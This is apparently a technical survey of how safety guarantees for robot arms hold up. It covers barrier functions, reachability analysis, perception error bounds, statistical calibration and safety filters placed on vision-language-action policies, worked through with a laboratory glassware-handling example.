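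The motors and brakes must also be strong enough. An arm that follows the limit from 0.50 m must initially decelerate at 0.40 m/s². With α at 5 per second, the filter would allow 2 m/s at the same distance and then require a deceleration of 10 m/s², 25 times as much. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives the general condition for a robot whose commands can be of any size, which requires the designer to check only the states where commands don't affect how h changes. Real motors have limits, so the designer must check the other states too.

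For example, an arm moving at 1.2 m/s that can brake at 1.5 m/s² needs 0.48 m to stop. If it is 0.50 m from the hand, h is still 0.40 m, but no command can prevent it from breaking the limit. One remedy is to subtract the stopping distance v²/(2b) from h, where b is the maximum deceleration. Ames and colleagues describe a more general version, in which the designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and uses the smallest margin that would occur during it as the new h.

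Motors produce forces, which change the arm's acceleration, whereas h depends on its position. A command therefore has no immediate effect on dh/dt. Ames and colleagues solve this by applying the condition twice, first to h and then to

h₁ = dh/dt + αh

The proof assumes that h and h₁ are both zero or more at the start. With α at 1 per second, an arm that starts 0.50 m away and is already approaching at 0.60 m/s has an h₁ of −0.20 m/s, so the proof doesn't cover it.

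The proof also assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously, but a computer does so at intervals. If the arm holds a speed of αh for an interval Δt, its remaining margin becomes h(1 − αΔt). With α at 1 per second and ten checks a second, each interval uses up a tenth of the remaining margin. If α is 2 per second and the filter checks only at the start of each one-second chunk of actions, an arm with a margin of 0.40 m could travel 0.80 m before the next check. The policy can still plan in chunks, but the filter has to check far more often.

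Finally, h must be correct, which is difficult to ensure when a network estimates the distance from camera images. The person's movement also affects h. If the hand moves towards the arm at 0.50 m/s, the arm has to retreat at 0.10 m/s to keep the closing speed at 0.40 m/s, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it. Zanella and colleagues ask what a stationary robot could do to remain safe when someone runs into it. A distance guarantee has to assume a limit on how fast people move, and a force limit is still useful if someone exceeds that speed.

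### Reachability analysis

A designer has to find a suitable h for a barrier function, which can be hard for a complicated robot. Reachability analysis instead calculates which states are safe. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, give a version for a robot that acts in discrete steps:

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, such as the distance minus the clearance, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it takes the best possible actions from s onward. If V(s) is zero or more, the robot can stay safe indefinitely; otherwise, failure is unavoidable.

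For the arm travelling at 1.2 m/s, the best action is to brake fully. The arm would then stop 0.02 m from the hand, so V is −0.08 m, although the current margin is 0.40 m. The calculation accounts for braking distance automatically, provided that f includes the limits of the brakes.

The drawback of exact reachability is the amount of computing it needs. On a grid with 100 values for each quantity, distance and speed give 10,000 states. A six-joint arm has six angles and six joint speeds, which give 10²⁴ states, even without including a person or a glass in the model. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but Nakamura and colleagues point out that these approximations have no formal guarantee. Exact reachability therefore suits simplified models with few quantities.

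### Contact, friction, cloth and liquids

Like the theorems on imitation learning, the barrier proof needs smooth dynamics, and the dynamics aren't smooth when a robot makes contact with something. For a walking robot, Ames and colleagues use one set of equations while a foot swings and a separate formula for the moment it lands. This approach is manageable if the designer knows which foot will land, and where. A gripper that reaches into a full rack may touch a wire, the intended glass or a neighboring glass, and each of these contacts needs its own model.

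A proof that a grasp will hold depends on the friction coefficient, which a robot can rarely determine from camera images. Suppose two fingers hold a 300 g glass from the sides. If the coefficient is 0.4, each finger must press with at least 3.7 N to hold it. If the glass is wet and the coefficient is 0.2, each must press with at least 7.4 N. A proof that 5 N per finger is enough would be correct for a coefficient of 0.4, but the wet glass would still fall.

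Cloth and liquids are also hard to model, because a few numbers can't describe their state. The shape of a folded towel depends on the position of every part of it, and the folds hide many of those parts from the camera. Nakamura and colleagues cite spilling as a constraint that is extremely hard to express as a formula. An engineer can substitute a simpler rule, such as keeping a flask within 10 degrees of upright and accelerating it gently. A barrier function can enforce that rule, but someone has to establish by experiment how full the flask can be before the rule no longer prevents spills.

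### Tasks and hazards outside the proof

All these guarantees concern a limit that the robot must not cross. Zanella and colleagues observe that a robot can trivially satisfy a safety standard by staying switched off. Ames and colleagues show how to combine a barrier function with a condition that drives the robot towards its goal. When the two conflict, their controller relaxes the goal condition and keeps the barrier. If someone leaves a hand in the rack, the arm will wait until the hand is gone, and the proof will still hold. The proof doesn't show whether the glasses will reach the shelf, so the owner still needs a measured success rate.

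A guarantee also covers only the hazards its designer wrote into it. A barrier function for the distance between gripper and hand does not stop the robot's elbow from hitting someone, unless the elbow has its own barrier function. The limit of 1.36 m/s applies to contact with a hand. For the face, the specification gives a force of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 4.4 kg, with no allowance for brief impacts, and these values would limit the same arm to 0.13 m/s. DGUV wants the workplace layout to rule out contact with the head, but it also lists leaning over the work as foreseeable behaviour, and people lean over glass racks.

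The arm can stay within its speed cap and distance limit and still injure someone with what it carries. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot is acceptable if it handles a knife. Similarly, if the arm drops a cracked flask, the shards can injure someone who never touched the robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes the hazards of loads such as acids and bases, so a flask that reaches the rack with acid still in it needs a separate risk assessment.

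## Can a guarantee hold when the robot's state is read from camera images?

A barrier function slows an arm as it nears someone's hand, but it needs the distance to that hand. If a camera and a neural network supply the distance, the robot acts on an estimate. The guarantee can still hold if the engineer has a perception error bound, the largest allowed difference between the true state and the state estimated from images. It is easy to include this bound in the calculation but much harder to show that the network stays within it, especially in a new place.

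### Allowing for an error of known size

In the earlier example, h was the distance to the hand minus a required clearance of 0.10 m, and the arm could approach at a speed of up to αh. Let ĥ be the value of h calculated from the camera image, and suppose it is never wrong by more than e. The true h could then be as small as ĥ − e, so the safety filter uses that value instead:

dh/dt ≥ −α(ĥ − e)

Since ĥ − e is never larger than h, any command that meets this condition also meets the original one, so the original proof still works.

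If the network estimates a distance of 0.50 m, ĥ is 0.40 m. With α at 1 per second, allowing for an error of up to 0.05 m lowers the permitted speed from 0.40 to 0.35 m/s. The loss matters more at close range. At an estimated 0.20 m, the permitted speed halves from 0.10 to 0.05 m/s, and at 0.15 m the arm has to stop, although the hand may actually be 0.20 m away.

The network can also be wrong about direction. If it places a hand half a metre away 5 cm too far to one side, the direction to the hand is off by about 6 degrees. An arm moving at 0.50 m/s at right angles to the estimated direction could then be approaching the hand at 0.05 m/s. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) extend barrier functions to the general problem of choosing safe commands from imperfect measurements in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They tested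 the method on a simulated Segway and used it to decide how to sample data for the perception model and to calculate how much error the model may have.

An engineer can first set the tolerable error and then require the network to meet it. If a job requires the arm to approach at 0.25 m/s from an estimated 0.50 m, the estimate there may be off by at most 0.15 m. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods, called perception contracts, that work this way, calculating an accuracy limit strict enough to prove the whole closed loop safe. According to Peper and colleagues, nobody had investigated how these methods perform when the images differ from those used to build the original model.

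The guarantee can fail when the measurement error exceeds the assumed bound, as can happen with clear glass. Suppose the arm must keep 0.10 m away from a tall glass cylinder. The gripper is 0.05 m from the cylinder, but the depth camera measures through the glass to the wall behind it, 0.50 m away. The error is 0.45 m, and the true h is −0.05 m, which means the arm is already too close. A filter that allows for 0.05 m of error still lets the arm move forward at 0.35 m/s, and at that speed it would hit the glass in about 0.14 seconds. The engineer could raise the allowance to 0.45 m, but then the arm would have to stop at a measured distance of 0.55 m from every obstacle and could never reach into a rack.

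### Where an error bound can come from

An earlier paper by Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, derives an error bound from training data. It describes vision as two maps. The map q turns the state x into an image. Nobody can write q down, because it depends on the camera, the light and everything in view. The map p is the learned model, which turns the image back into a physical quantity such as the robot's position. The perception error at x is therefore

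error(x) = p(q(x)) − true position at x

Engineers can measure this error wherever they know the true position, including at the training points. For the states in between, they need an assumption about how quickly the error can change. Let S be the largest change in error per metre of distance from a training point, for distances up to some radius r. Then, within that radius,

size of error at x ≤ size of error at the training point + S × distance to the training point

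If the error at a training point is 0.02 m, S is 0.1 and the robot is 0.3 m from that point, the error is at most 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.05 m, which is the allowance used in the barrier example. The lemma gives no bound beyond the radius r.

S also has to be estimated from data. Dean and colleagues take extra images at closely spaced states around each training point and use the steepest slope they find. The number of images doesn't depend on the number of pixels, which makes the method feasible for cameras, but it grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe the state. With samples spaced at a tenth of r, the method needs about 100 images around each training point if the state is a position on a plane, and about a million if it is a full pose with three coordinates and three angles.

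The steepest measured slope may be lower than the true maximum, because the error could jump between two samples. Dean and colleagues prove how large a margin to add, but the margin depends on a limit on how abruptly the error can change between neighbouring states. That limit is an assumption about the camera, the scene and the network, and it is doubtful for glassware, where a reflection can appear or vanish when the viewpoint moves by a few millimetres.

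### Keeping the robot near its training points

The argument so far is circular. The error is small only while the robot stays near its training points, and the robot stays near them only if perception errors don't lead it away. Dean and colleagues resolve this by bounding both quantities together. Let D be the robot's greatest distance from the training points if its perception were perfect, and let R be the largest error at those points. G is the most that the controller can amplify a perception error into a deviation. Then

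distance ≤ D + G × error

error ≤ R + S × distance

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives, as long as SG is below 1,

error ≤ (R + SD) / (1 − SG)

If R = 0.02 m, S = 0.1, D = 0.1 m, r = 0.3 m and G = 4, the error is at most 0.03/0.6 = 0.05 m, and the robot stays within 0.1 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.3 m of its training points. This distance does not exceed r, the radius within which the slope is known, so the proof holds. If G is 5, the bounds rise to 0.06 m and 0.4 m, so the robot could leave that radius and the proof fails.

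The engineer can lower G by making the controller react less strongly to the camera, but the robot will then follow its planned path less closely. The robot's dynamics also limit how far G can fall. Dean and colleagues found that, in general, a better proof could not relax the condition. For a certain class of systems, once SG reaches 1, some error pattern with slope S prevents the robot from settling at its target.

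The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a vehicle with simplified dynamics followed a repeating path using images from a dashboard camera. One version of the perception map was a neural network trained on about 30,000 images. Another was a visual mapping program that matched each new image to a database of about 200 reference images. Across 200 runs, controllers designed with the limit on G kept the vehicle near the training data. Standard controllers, which ignore how the error grows with distance from that data, steered the vehicle away from it until perception and control both failed.

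The comparison supports the theory's main point that the controller affects the network's accuracy. It is weaker evidence for a robot arm working among people, because the team knew the vehicle's equations of motion, which were linear. Dean and colleagues also note that the mapping program may break the smoothness assumption when it fails to match an image. The safe runs with that program are therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't fully explain.

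### A new camera or scene

The proof assumes that q is one fixed map. R and S describe p and q combined, so a new camera position, lamp, background or type of glass can change R and S even if the network's weights stay the same.

A small change can void the guarantee. In the example with G = 4, if the 9 mm shift from the earlier one-degree camera error raises R from 0.02 to 0.029 m, the error limit rises to 0.065 m and the distance limit to 0.36 m. That distance exceeds the 0.3 m radius, so the guarantee no longer holds, although the arm might still work well.

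People cause a different problem, because someone leaning across the rack changes the image without changing the arm's own state, so q is no longer a function of that state. Dean and colleagues say that many of their results extend to random changes in the image, such as sparse occlusions, provided the network's response to them stays bounded. A person who blocks half the rack from view is a larger disturbance than a sparse occlusion.

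After such a change, engineers must measure the error bound again on images for which they know the true state. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps this work small. The method passes each image through DINO, a pretrained image network, and then through a small learned network that reduces the result to a few numbers related to the robot's state. The researchers measure the errors in these numbers and fit a smooth curve above them, so the bound is larger where the camera's view is poor.

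The method then plans a route and a feedback controller together. It calculates a "tube" around the route, containing every state the robot could reach if the errors stay within their bounds, and keeps the tube clear of obstacles. Unlike the 2019 method, it works with nonlinear dynamics and can choose a route that improves what the robot sees. In a simulated car park with a patch hidden from the overhead camera, the car drove around the patch. A comparison controller that planned as if perception were perfect drove through the patch, which left the car with a wider range of possible positions.

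Leeman and colleagues say that a new environment requires recalibrating only the error bound, without changing the perception network. They varied the number of calibration images and measured how often the car's error bound held at 500 random states. The last column gives the chance that the error exceeds its bound at least once during the car's 30-step task, assuming errors at different steps are independent.

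| Calibration images | States where the bound held | Chance of at least one excess in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.4% | 93% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 91% |
| 250 | 97.4% | 55% |
| 500 | 99% | 26% |
| 1,500 | 99% | 26% |

Fifty images are very few, but a bound that holds at 91.4% of states would probably fail at some point in most runs. The last column may overstate the problem, since neighbouring states tend to have similar errors. An error above the bound doesn't always cause a collision either, because the tube allows for the worst combination of errors.

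The car broke a constraint in 12 of 750 simulated runs (1.6%), compared with 6.5% of runs with the controller that assumed perfect perception. The proof rules out any violation while its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in those 12 runs. The error bound is the most likely one, because it held at no more than 99% of states. A simulated drone completed all its runs without a violation.

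A real small wheeled robot stayed inside its tube in all three test runs in an office. Three successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to 63%. Planning the simulated car's route took 3.6 seconds, which is acceptable when the obstacles stand still.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Another approach is to learn an approximation of q. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a network to generate the image a camera would take in a given state. The network has extra inputs that represent variations such as lighting. A verification program then calculates every state the robot could reach over a fixed number of steps, for all the images the network can produce.

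Doing this for every possible starting state would take too much computing, so the team samples N of them. If a fraction v of the samples pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

v − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

If all 1,000 sampled starting states pass, then with 95% confidence at least 95.7% of starting states are safe. The guarantee is called "semi-probabilistic" because it is statistical for starting states but covers the worst case for images.

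The guarantee assumes that the image generator can come within a fixed small distance of the real image in every state and visual condition. Photographs cannot prove this for conditions that nobody photographed. A generator trained on metal parts has probably never produced anything like a wet flask, so verifying the robot against its images would not show how the robot behaves with wet flasks. When Ma and colleagues moved from a driving simulator to a small physical car in a miniature city, they collected 400 new images, labelled them by hand and trained the generator further.

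### Calibrating over whole rooms

Statistical methods accept that the error will sometimes exceed its limit and bound how often this happens. Conformal prediction is one of the simplest. It starts with N calibration examples and gives each a score, with higher scores for larger errors. If a new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. To be exceeded with probability at most δ, the limit should be the calibration score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is

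(N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 examples and δ = 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest score. The method needs no assumptions about how the network works or the shape of the error distribution, but a smaller δ requires more examples. With 99 examples and δ below 1%, the formula calls for the 100th smallest of 99 scores, so no finite limit exists. A guarantee that the limit is exceeded at most one time in a thousand requires at least 999 examples.

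Dixit and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide how far their four-legged robot should enlarge the boxes it draws around chairs. They treated each room as one example and scored it by how far every box must grow on each side to enclose all the chairs when viewed from any sampled position. Because the worst position sets the score, the guarantee holds whatever route the planner chooses, so closed-loop distribution shift doesn't invalidate it.

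With about 400 simulated rooms, an 85% guarantee required enlarging each box by 0.73 m on every side. When the team averaged over positions instead, the boxes needed only 0.02 m. Boxes enlarged by 0.73 m could block most of a room, so the robot combines its views as it moves. If the enlarged boxes contain every chair from every position, any spot outside the boxes in one view must be free, and the robot can permanently remove it from the blocked area, provided that nobody moves the chairs.

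Dixit and colleagues then tested the robot in 30 real arrangements of four to eight chairs. With the worst-case calibration, it stayed safe in 27 of them (90%). With the average-based calibration, it failed to detect part of an obstacle in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The 90% rate is consistent with the guaranteed 85%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%, so it can't confirm the guarantee. The calibration rooms were also simulated, and the theorem applies to the real ones only if the simulated rooms were representative of them.

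The 85% refers to rooms, not runs. If an owner's laboratory is one of the 15% where the limit is too small, the robot may miss the same obstacle every day. A manufacturer with hundreds of customers can use the figure to predict how many will have trouble, but an individual owner can't use it to tell which group their laboratory is in.

For the glassware job, the calibration rooms would have to be laboratories with similar racks, glasses and lighting, because a limit calibrated on chairs doesn't apply to flasks. People moving around the laboratory would also violate the assumption that obstacles stay still. An allowance near 0.73 m would keep the gripper out of the rack, so the method would need a much more accurate detector.

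### Guarantees for the whole policy

Conformal calibration can correct a finished detector, but it has to be combined with a planner that is safe when its map is correct. A research group at Princeton has instead bounded the failure rate of an entire policy, from camera image to action, using PAC-Bayes theory. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Training produces a probability distribution P over policies instead of a single policy, and the team must fix a starting distribution P₀ before looking at the training environments. One common form of the bound states that, with confidence 1 − δ,

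failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in training + √( [KL(P, P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N )

N is the number of training environments, and KL measures how far training moved P away from P₀. Memorising the training environments usually requires moving P far from P₀, which raises the bound. With 1,000 environments, a KL of 5 and 99% confidence, the second term adds 8.3 percentage points to the training failure rate. Reducing that term to one point would take about 80,000 environments.

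Princeton University's *Machine learning guarantees robots' performance in unknown territory*, a news article from 2020, describes a small drone whose policy the group trained on 1,000 simulated obstacle courses. They calculated a guaranteed success rate of 88.4%. The drone then flew down a real corridor among cardboard cylinders and avoided them all in 18 of 20 trials. As with the chairs, the results are consistent with the guarantee, but there are too few trials to confirm it because the confidence interval for the success rate runs from 68% to 99%.

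Another experiment is closer to the glassware job. After training in simulation on mugs of various sizes, shapes and materials, a real arm picked up 25 different mugs by their rims. The group's leader, Anirudha Majumdar, put its guarantees at about 80% to 95%, depending on the task, and said that 95% is probably not good enough for a drone in a real environment. It would not be good enough for glassware either, because a robot that fails on 5% of glasses breaks or drops about one in every rack of 20.

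These bounds cover places the robot has never seen, but only if those places come from the same distribution as the training environments. Training on courses with randomly placed cylinders can support a claim about another such course, but not about a corridor with people in it. Dixit and colleagues add that this approach requires end-to-end training and a good choice of P₀, so an owner can't simply apply it to a policy someone else has already trained.

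Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, study finished policies that turn images directly into actions. Their method doesn't assume that q or the equations of motion are known. In one version, a world model predicts the next images from recent ones, and a second network estimates the probability that the robot will stay safe. Conformal calibration then adjusts these estimates so that when the estimate is 90%, the robot stays safe about 90% of the time.

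Mao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems and on small physical racing cars. If the images change, the second network adapts without new labels, and the team reports that it remained accurate. The method could suit a vision-language-action model, because the model would not need to produce a distance for a barrier function. However, the method only outputs a warning, so an engineer still has to decide what the arm should do if it is holding a glass when the estimated probability of staying safe drops.

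### Measuring how well a new place fits

With all these methods, the owner must judge whether a new place is similar enough to the old one. Peper and colleagues calculate a probability that it is. Their example is the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top. A neural network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture, and a policy uses that estimate and the car's true speed to choose the direction of thrust.

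The team divided the possible positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 images in each. For each tile, they counted how often the network's error fell into each of several size ranges and calculated a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for each frequency. They combined these intervals with the car's known dynamics to build a model that specifies, for each tile, where the car might go next and a range for the probability of each estimation error. A model-checking program then calculates the lowest probability of reaching the goal that these probability ranges allow.

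This produces a guarantee with two levels. With confidence 1 − α, the intervals contain the network's true error frequencies, and if they do, the car succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. Peper and colleagues report a success probability of at least 0.9991 for two starting states. In both, the car starts only a few steps from the goal and is already moving towards it at or near top speed, so the figure doesn't apply to the harder task of starting from the valley.

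The team records more runs in a new place and again compares the network's estimates with the true states. From these data they calculate a range of plausible error frequencies and the probability, 1 − γ, that the new frequencies lie inside the old intervals. The guarantee is then that the new place fits the model with probability 1 − γ and that, if it does, the robot succeeds with probability at least 1 − β.

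Suppose an owner is 95% sure that the laboratory fits a model with a success probability of 99.9%. If it doesn't fit, nothing is known about the success rate, so the overall assurance is 0.95 × 0.999, or 94.9%. Proving a higher success rate within the model would barely raise this figure, so the owner would need to be more certain that the model fits. Wider intervals make a fit more likely, but they also include worse cases in the model checker's calculation, which lowers the guaranteed success rate.

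The team checked the mountain car only at the noise level used to build the model. They tested changed environments on a simpler simulation without a camera, in which an agent moves towards a waypoint whose estimated position contains random errors. They created new environments by adding a constant offset to the estimates. The probability of a fit was between 65% and 78% in four data sets without an offset, and zero in all ten with one.

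This is a clear separation, but the offsets were large. The agent's success rate fell from 100% to 50.5% at the smallest offset and 2.5% at the largest, a drop an owner would notice after a few trials. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they couldn't determine whether those environments still fitted the model. Even an unchanged environment scored no higher than 78%.

These scores are medians over all the tiles, but the theorem applies to the most conservative version of the method, which uses the lowest score of any tile. The team chose the median because tiles with few data points can have very low scores by chance. But the median can stay high when fewer than half of the tiles have a problem, for example if a camera gives good distances everywhere except near a row of clear flasks that the arm is heading for.

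The method also needs a known control rule and known dynamics, and it checks only whether the perception errors have changed. In the glassware job, the gripper, the load and the contact forces change along with the images. The system could therefore pass the perception test even though the equations of motion behind the guarantee no longer describe the arm. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that the method's models become large even for the mountain car, a simple system with two state variables; a six-joint arm has at least twelve.

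## What is gained by coupling a learned policy with a physics model?

A robot that couples a learned policy with a barrier function can handle objects that nobody has described in equations and still keep its arm clear of an obstacle, whatever the policy outputs. The most direct way to get both benefits is to put a safety filter between a VLA and the robot's motors. Engineers can also build physics into the predictive model, or train a world model to replace the written equations.

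### From camera image to corrected action

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter called AEGIS to an existing VLA without retraining it. At the start of a run, a vision-language model receives a camera image and the instruction and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A second network draws a box around that object in the image. AEGIS converts the depth measurements inside the box from two cameras into points in the room. It discards the 20% of points farthest from their centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster and computes the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that encloses it. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.

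The barrier quantity h is the gap between the two ellipsoids. Twenty times a second, AEGIS looks for the command u that is closest to the policy's own command and still satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

When the gripper is 1 cm from an obstacle, the filter limits its approach speed to 0.10 m/s. Leaving rotation aside, if the policy commands 0.30 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.10 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.10 m/s and keeps the sideways speed, so the gripper slides past the obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. The calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds, roughly a fiftieth of the policy's computing time.

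Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with everyday objects placed near the target or in the arm's path. Across 1,600 simulated runs, π0.5 alone avoided all collisions in 17.1% and completed the task in 57.8%. Adding the AEGIS filter raised collision avoidance to 68.9% and task completion to 67.5%. Task completion rose because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles, which then hid or blocked the target.

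On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the policy may then fail to recover. This is the compounding-error problem of imitation learning, except that the filter causes the first deviation.

Collisions still occurred in 31% of runs. The theorem behind AEGIS rules out contact between gripper and obstacle only if the system has picked the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Learned models choose and locate the obstacle, and Hu and colleagues trace most of the remaining collisions to a wrongly chosen object, a wrong location or an ellipsoid that was too small. Discarding the farthest 20% of points removes noise, but it could also remove the neck of a tall flask.

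### The rest of the arm and the held glass

Some of the other collisions involved parts of the arm outside AEGIS's guarantee, which covers only the gripper and not the object it holds. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends the protection to the whole arm and the held object.

Their filter divides the workspace into small cells and marks the ones that contain something. It then computes h everywhere in the free space by solving Poisson's equation:

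∇²h = f, with f negative everywhere and h = 0 on every obstacle's surface

In one dimension, between two walls a distance L apart and with f = −2, the solution is h = x(L − x), which is zero at both walls and highest halfway between them. In a cluttered room, the equation still gives a single smooth h for any number of obstacles of any shape, so the robot doesn't need a model to identify the most dangerous obstacle.

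The filter covers the arm's surface with sample points and imposes the barrier condition at each one. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing of the points to protect the surface between them. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points around that object.

Wilkinson and colleagues compared this filter with AEGIS on the same 1,600 SafeLIBERO runs. They used a stricter check for contacts and ran every method at 100 steps a second, so their figures for AEGIS differ slightly from the original ones.

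| Filter on π0.5 | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held object unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Collisions occurred in 27.0% of runs with AEGIS and 8.8% with VLPSA, and most of that improvement came from protecting the held object. VLPSA did not increase the share of tasks completed without a collision, because it more often kept the arm from finishing. In the tasks that vary the target object, success fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0% with VLPSA. The policy sometimes tried to pick up an object that the filter was keeping it away from. An owner who cares more about avoiding broken glasses than finishing racks would still prefer VLPSA, but someone would have to help the arm when it gets stuck.

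The simulator supplied the obstacle's identity and noise-free sensing, so the 91.2% measures how well the geometry and control work when perception is almost perfect. On a real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues built the map from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. They had fine-tuned π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none of which contained obstacles. In the runs they report, the filtered arm picked up the banana without touching the surrounding clutter, and h stayed positive while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. They don't give a collision rate over repeated real trials.

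The map would be less reliable with glassware. VLPSA clears a cell when the sensors measure a surface well behind it, so a flask could disappear from the map if the sensors measure through it. The filter also has to clear the cells around an object the robot is meant to grasp, and it uses a detector's rectangular box to choose them. In a full rack, a box around one glass may include part of the next, and the filter would stop protecting that part.

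### Obstacles that move

AEGIS measures the obstacle once, at the start of the run. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the obstacle then moves. In their version of SafeLIBERO, an object moves into the arm's path over 1.5 seconds. On average across four groups of tasks, collisions occurred in 76% of runs with the unfiltered policy and in 71% with a filter that was given the obstacle's exact initial position but never updated it. Their filter, KNOWS, updates the positions at every step and reduced the rate to 27%.

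KNOWS uses a learned segmentation network to outline every movable object in each new image. It must also determine which object the robot is supposed to touch, and querying a separate vision-language model at every step would take too long. Park and colleagues found that one of π0.5's attention heads, components that determine which parts of the image influence the output, already concentrates on the object the arm is heading for. KNOWS reads the target from that head in under a millisecond and treats every other object as an obstacle. If no object stands out, it treats them all as obstacles.

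With stationary obstacles, 27% of runs with KNOWS had a collision, compared with 21% for the filter that received exact positions from the simulator. Learned perception probably accounts for part of that difference. A more serious problem would arise if the policy reached for the wrong flask, because KNOWS would then exempt that flask from protection. VLAs made this kind of mistake in earlier experiments, fetching the object from their training when the instruction named another. KNOWS also guards only the gripper, and Park and colleagues describe its h as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

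In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) protect more of the arm and track the obstacle as it moves. Their filter encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids. As in AEGIS, a vision-language model names the obstacle and a detector locates it at the start. Optical flow, a conventional algorithm, then follows patches of pixels from image to image and moves the obstacle's ellipsoid with them. In simulations of six kinds of motion, the robot disturbed the obstacle in 27.3% of runs, down from 65.6%, while task success barely changed.

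A small physical robot arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval for the contact rate with the filter is wide, from 4% to 46%.

Agarwal and Raghunathan also measured how much of the remaining risk comes from perception. When the obstacle moved 30 cm away during the run, the filter reduced collisions from 46.0% to 22.4%. Giving it the obstacle's exact shape and position reduced them only to 18.4%, so most of the remaining collisions have causes other than perception. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, the controller holds each command for a twentieth of a second, and the barrier condition ignores the obstacle's speed. When no command satisfies all the conditions, this filter passes on the policy's original command, whereas KNOWS stops the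 arm. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore present the reduction in collisions as an experimental result without a guarantee.

In six of the 624 runs, the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object. The average collision rate didn't reveal this error. In the shared laboratory, the same error could make the filter keep the arm away from a bottle while the arm moves towards someone's hand.

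### Physics inside the prediction

A filter changes a policy's output but not how the policy arrives at it. TossingBot, a throwing arm that Andy Zeng and colleagues presented in 2019, uses physics to calculate part of the action itself. The arm picks objects out of a bin and tosses them into boxes beyond its reach. If it releases an object at 45 degrees, and the box is a horizontal distance d away and a height z below the release point, the ballistic formula gives the release speed:

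v = √( g d² / (d + z) )

where g is 9.81 m/s². For a box 1 m away at the same height, v is 3.13 m/s. The formula assumes that the object leaves the gripper at exactly the gripper's speed and then meets no air resistance. Real objects slip or swing as the fingers open. If one leaves 5% too slowly, it lands about 10 cm short, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. TossingBot therefore uses a network to predict a correction δ from an image of the object, and throws at a speed of v + δ. This approach is called residual physics, since the network learns only what the formula leaves out.

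The formula alone can adapt to a new landing point, because d is one of its inputs, but it throws a ping-pong ball and a screwdriver at the same speed. A network alone can learn how objects differ, but it must also learn from practice throws how speed depends on distance, so it may miss badly when the box is farther away than in any of those throws. In the combination, the formula handles new distances, and the network can adjust for new objects that resemble familiar ones.

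The weakness is that nothing bounds the error of the learned correction. An engineer could limit δ to 0.2 m/s, which would keep the calculated landing point of the 1 m throw between 0.88 and 1.13 m. But this limits only the command, and an object that slips out of the fingers can still land outside that range. The same design could set the grip on a glass, with the friction formula giving a basic force and a network adjusting it. The network still couldn't tell that a glass was wet if it looked dry.

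Byravan (2019), in *Structured Deep Visual Dynamics Models for Robot Manipulation*, built a different piece of physics into a network. The network, called an SE3-Net, receives a three-dimensional image and an action. It divides the scene into a fixed number of parts and predicts one rotation R_k and one shift t_k for each part k. A point x then moves to

x′ = Σ m_k(x) (R_k x + t_k)

where m_k(x) is the weight with which the point belongs to part k. Training pushes these weights towards 0 or 1, so each part moves almost as a rigid body. Networks that predicted the motion of every point separately smeared objects across the image. SE3-Nets also had much smaller errors when Byravan fed their predictions back in to look several steps ahead.

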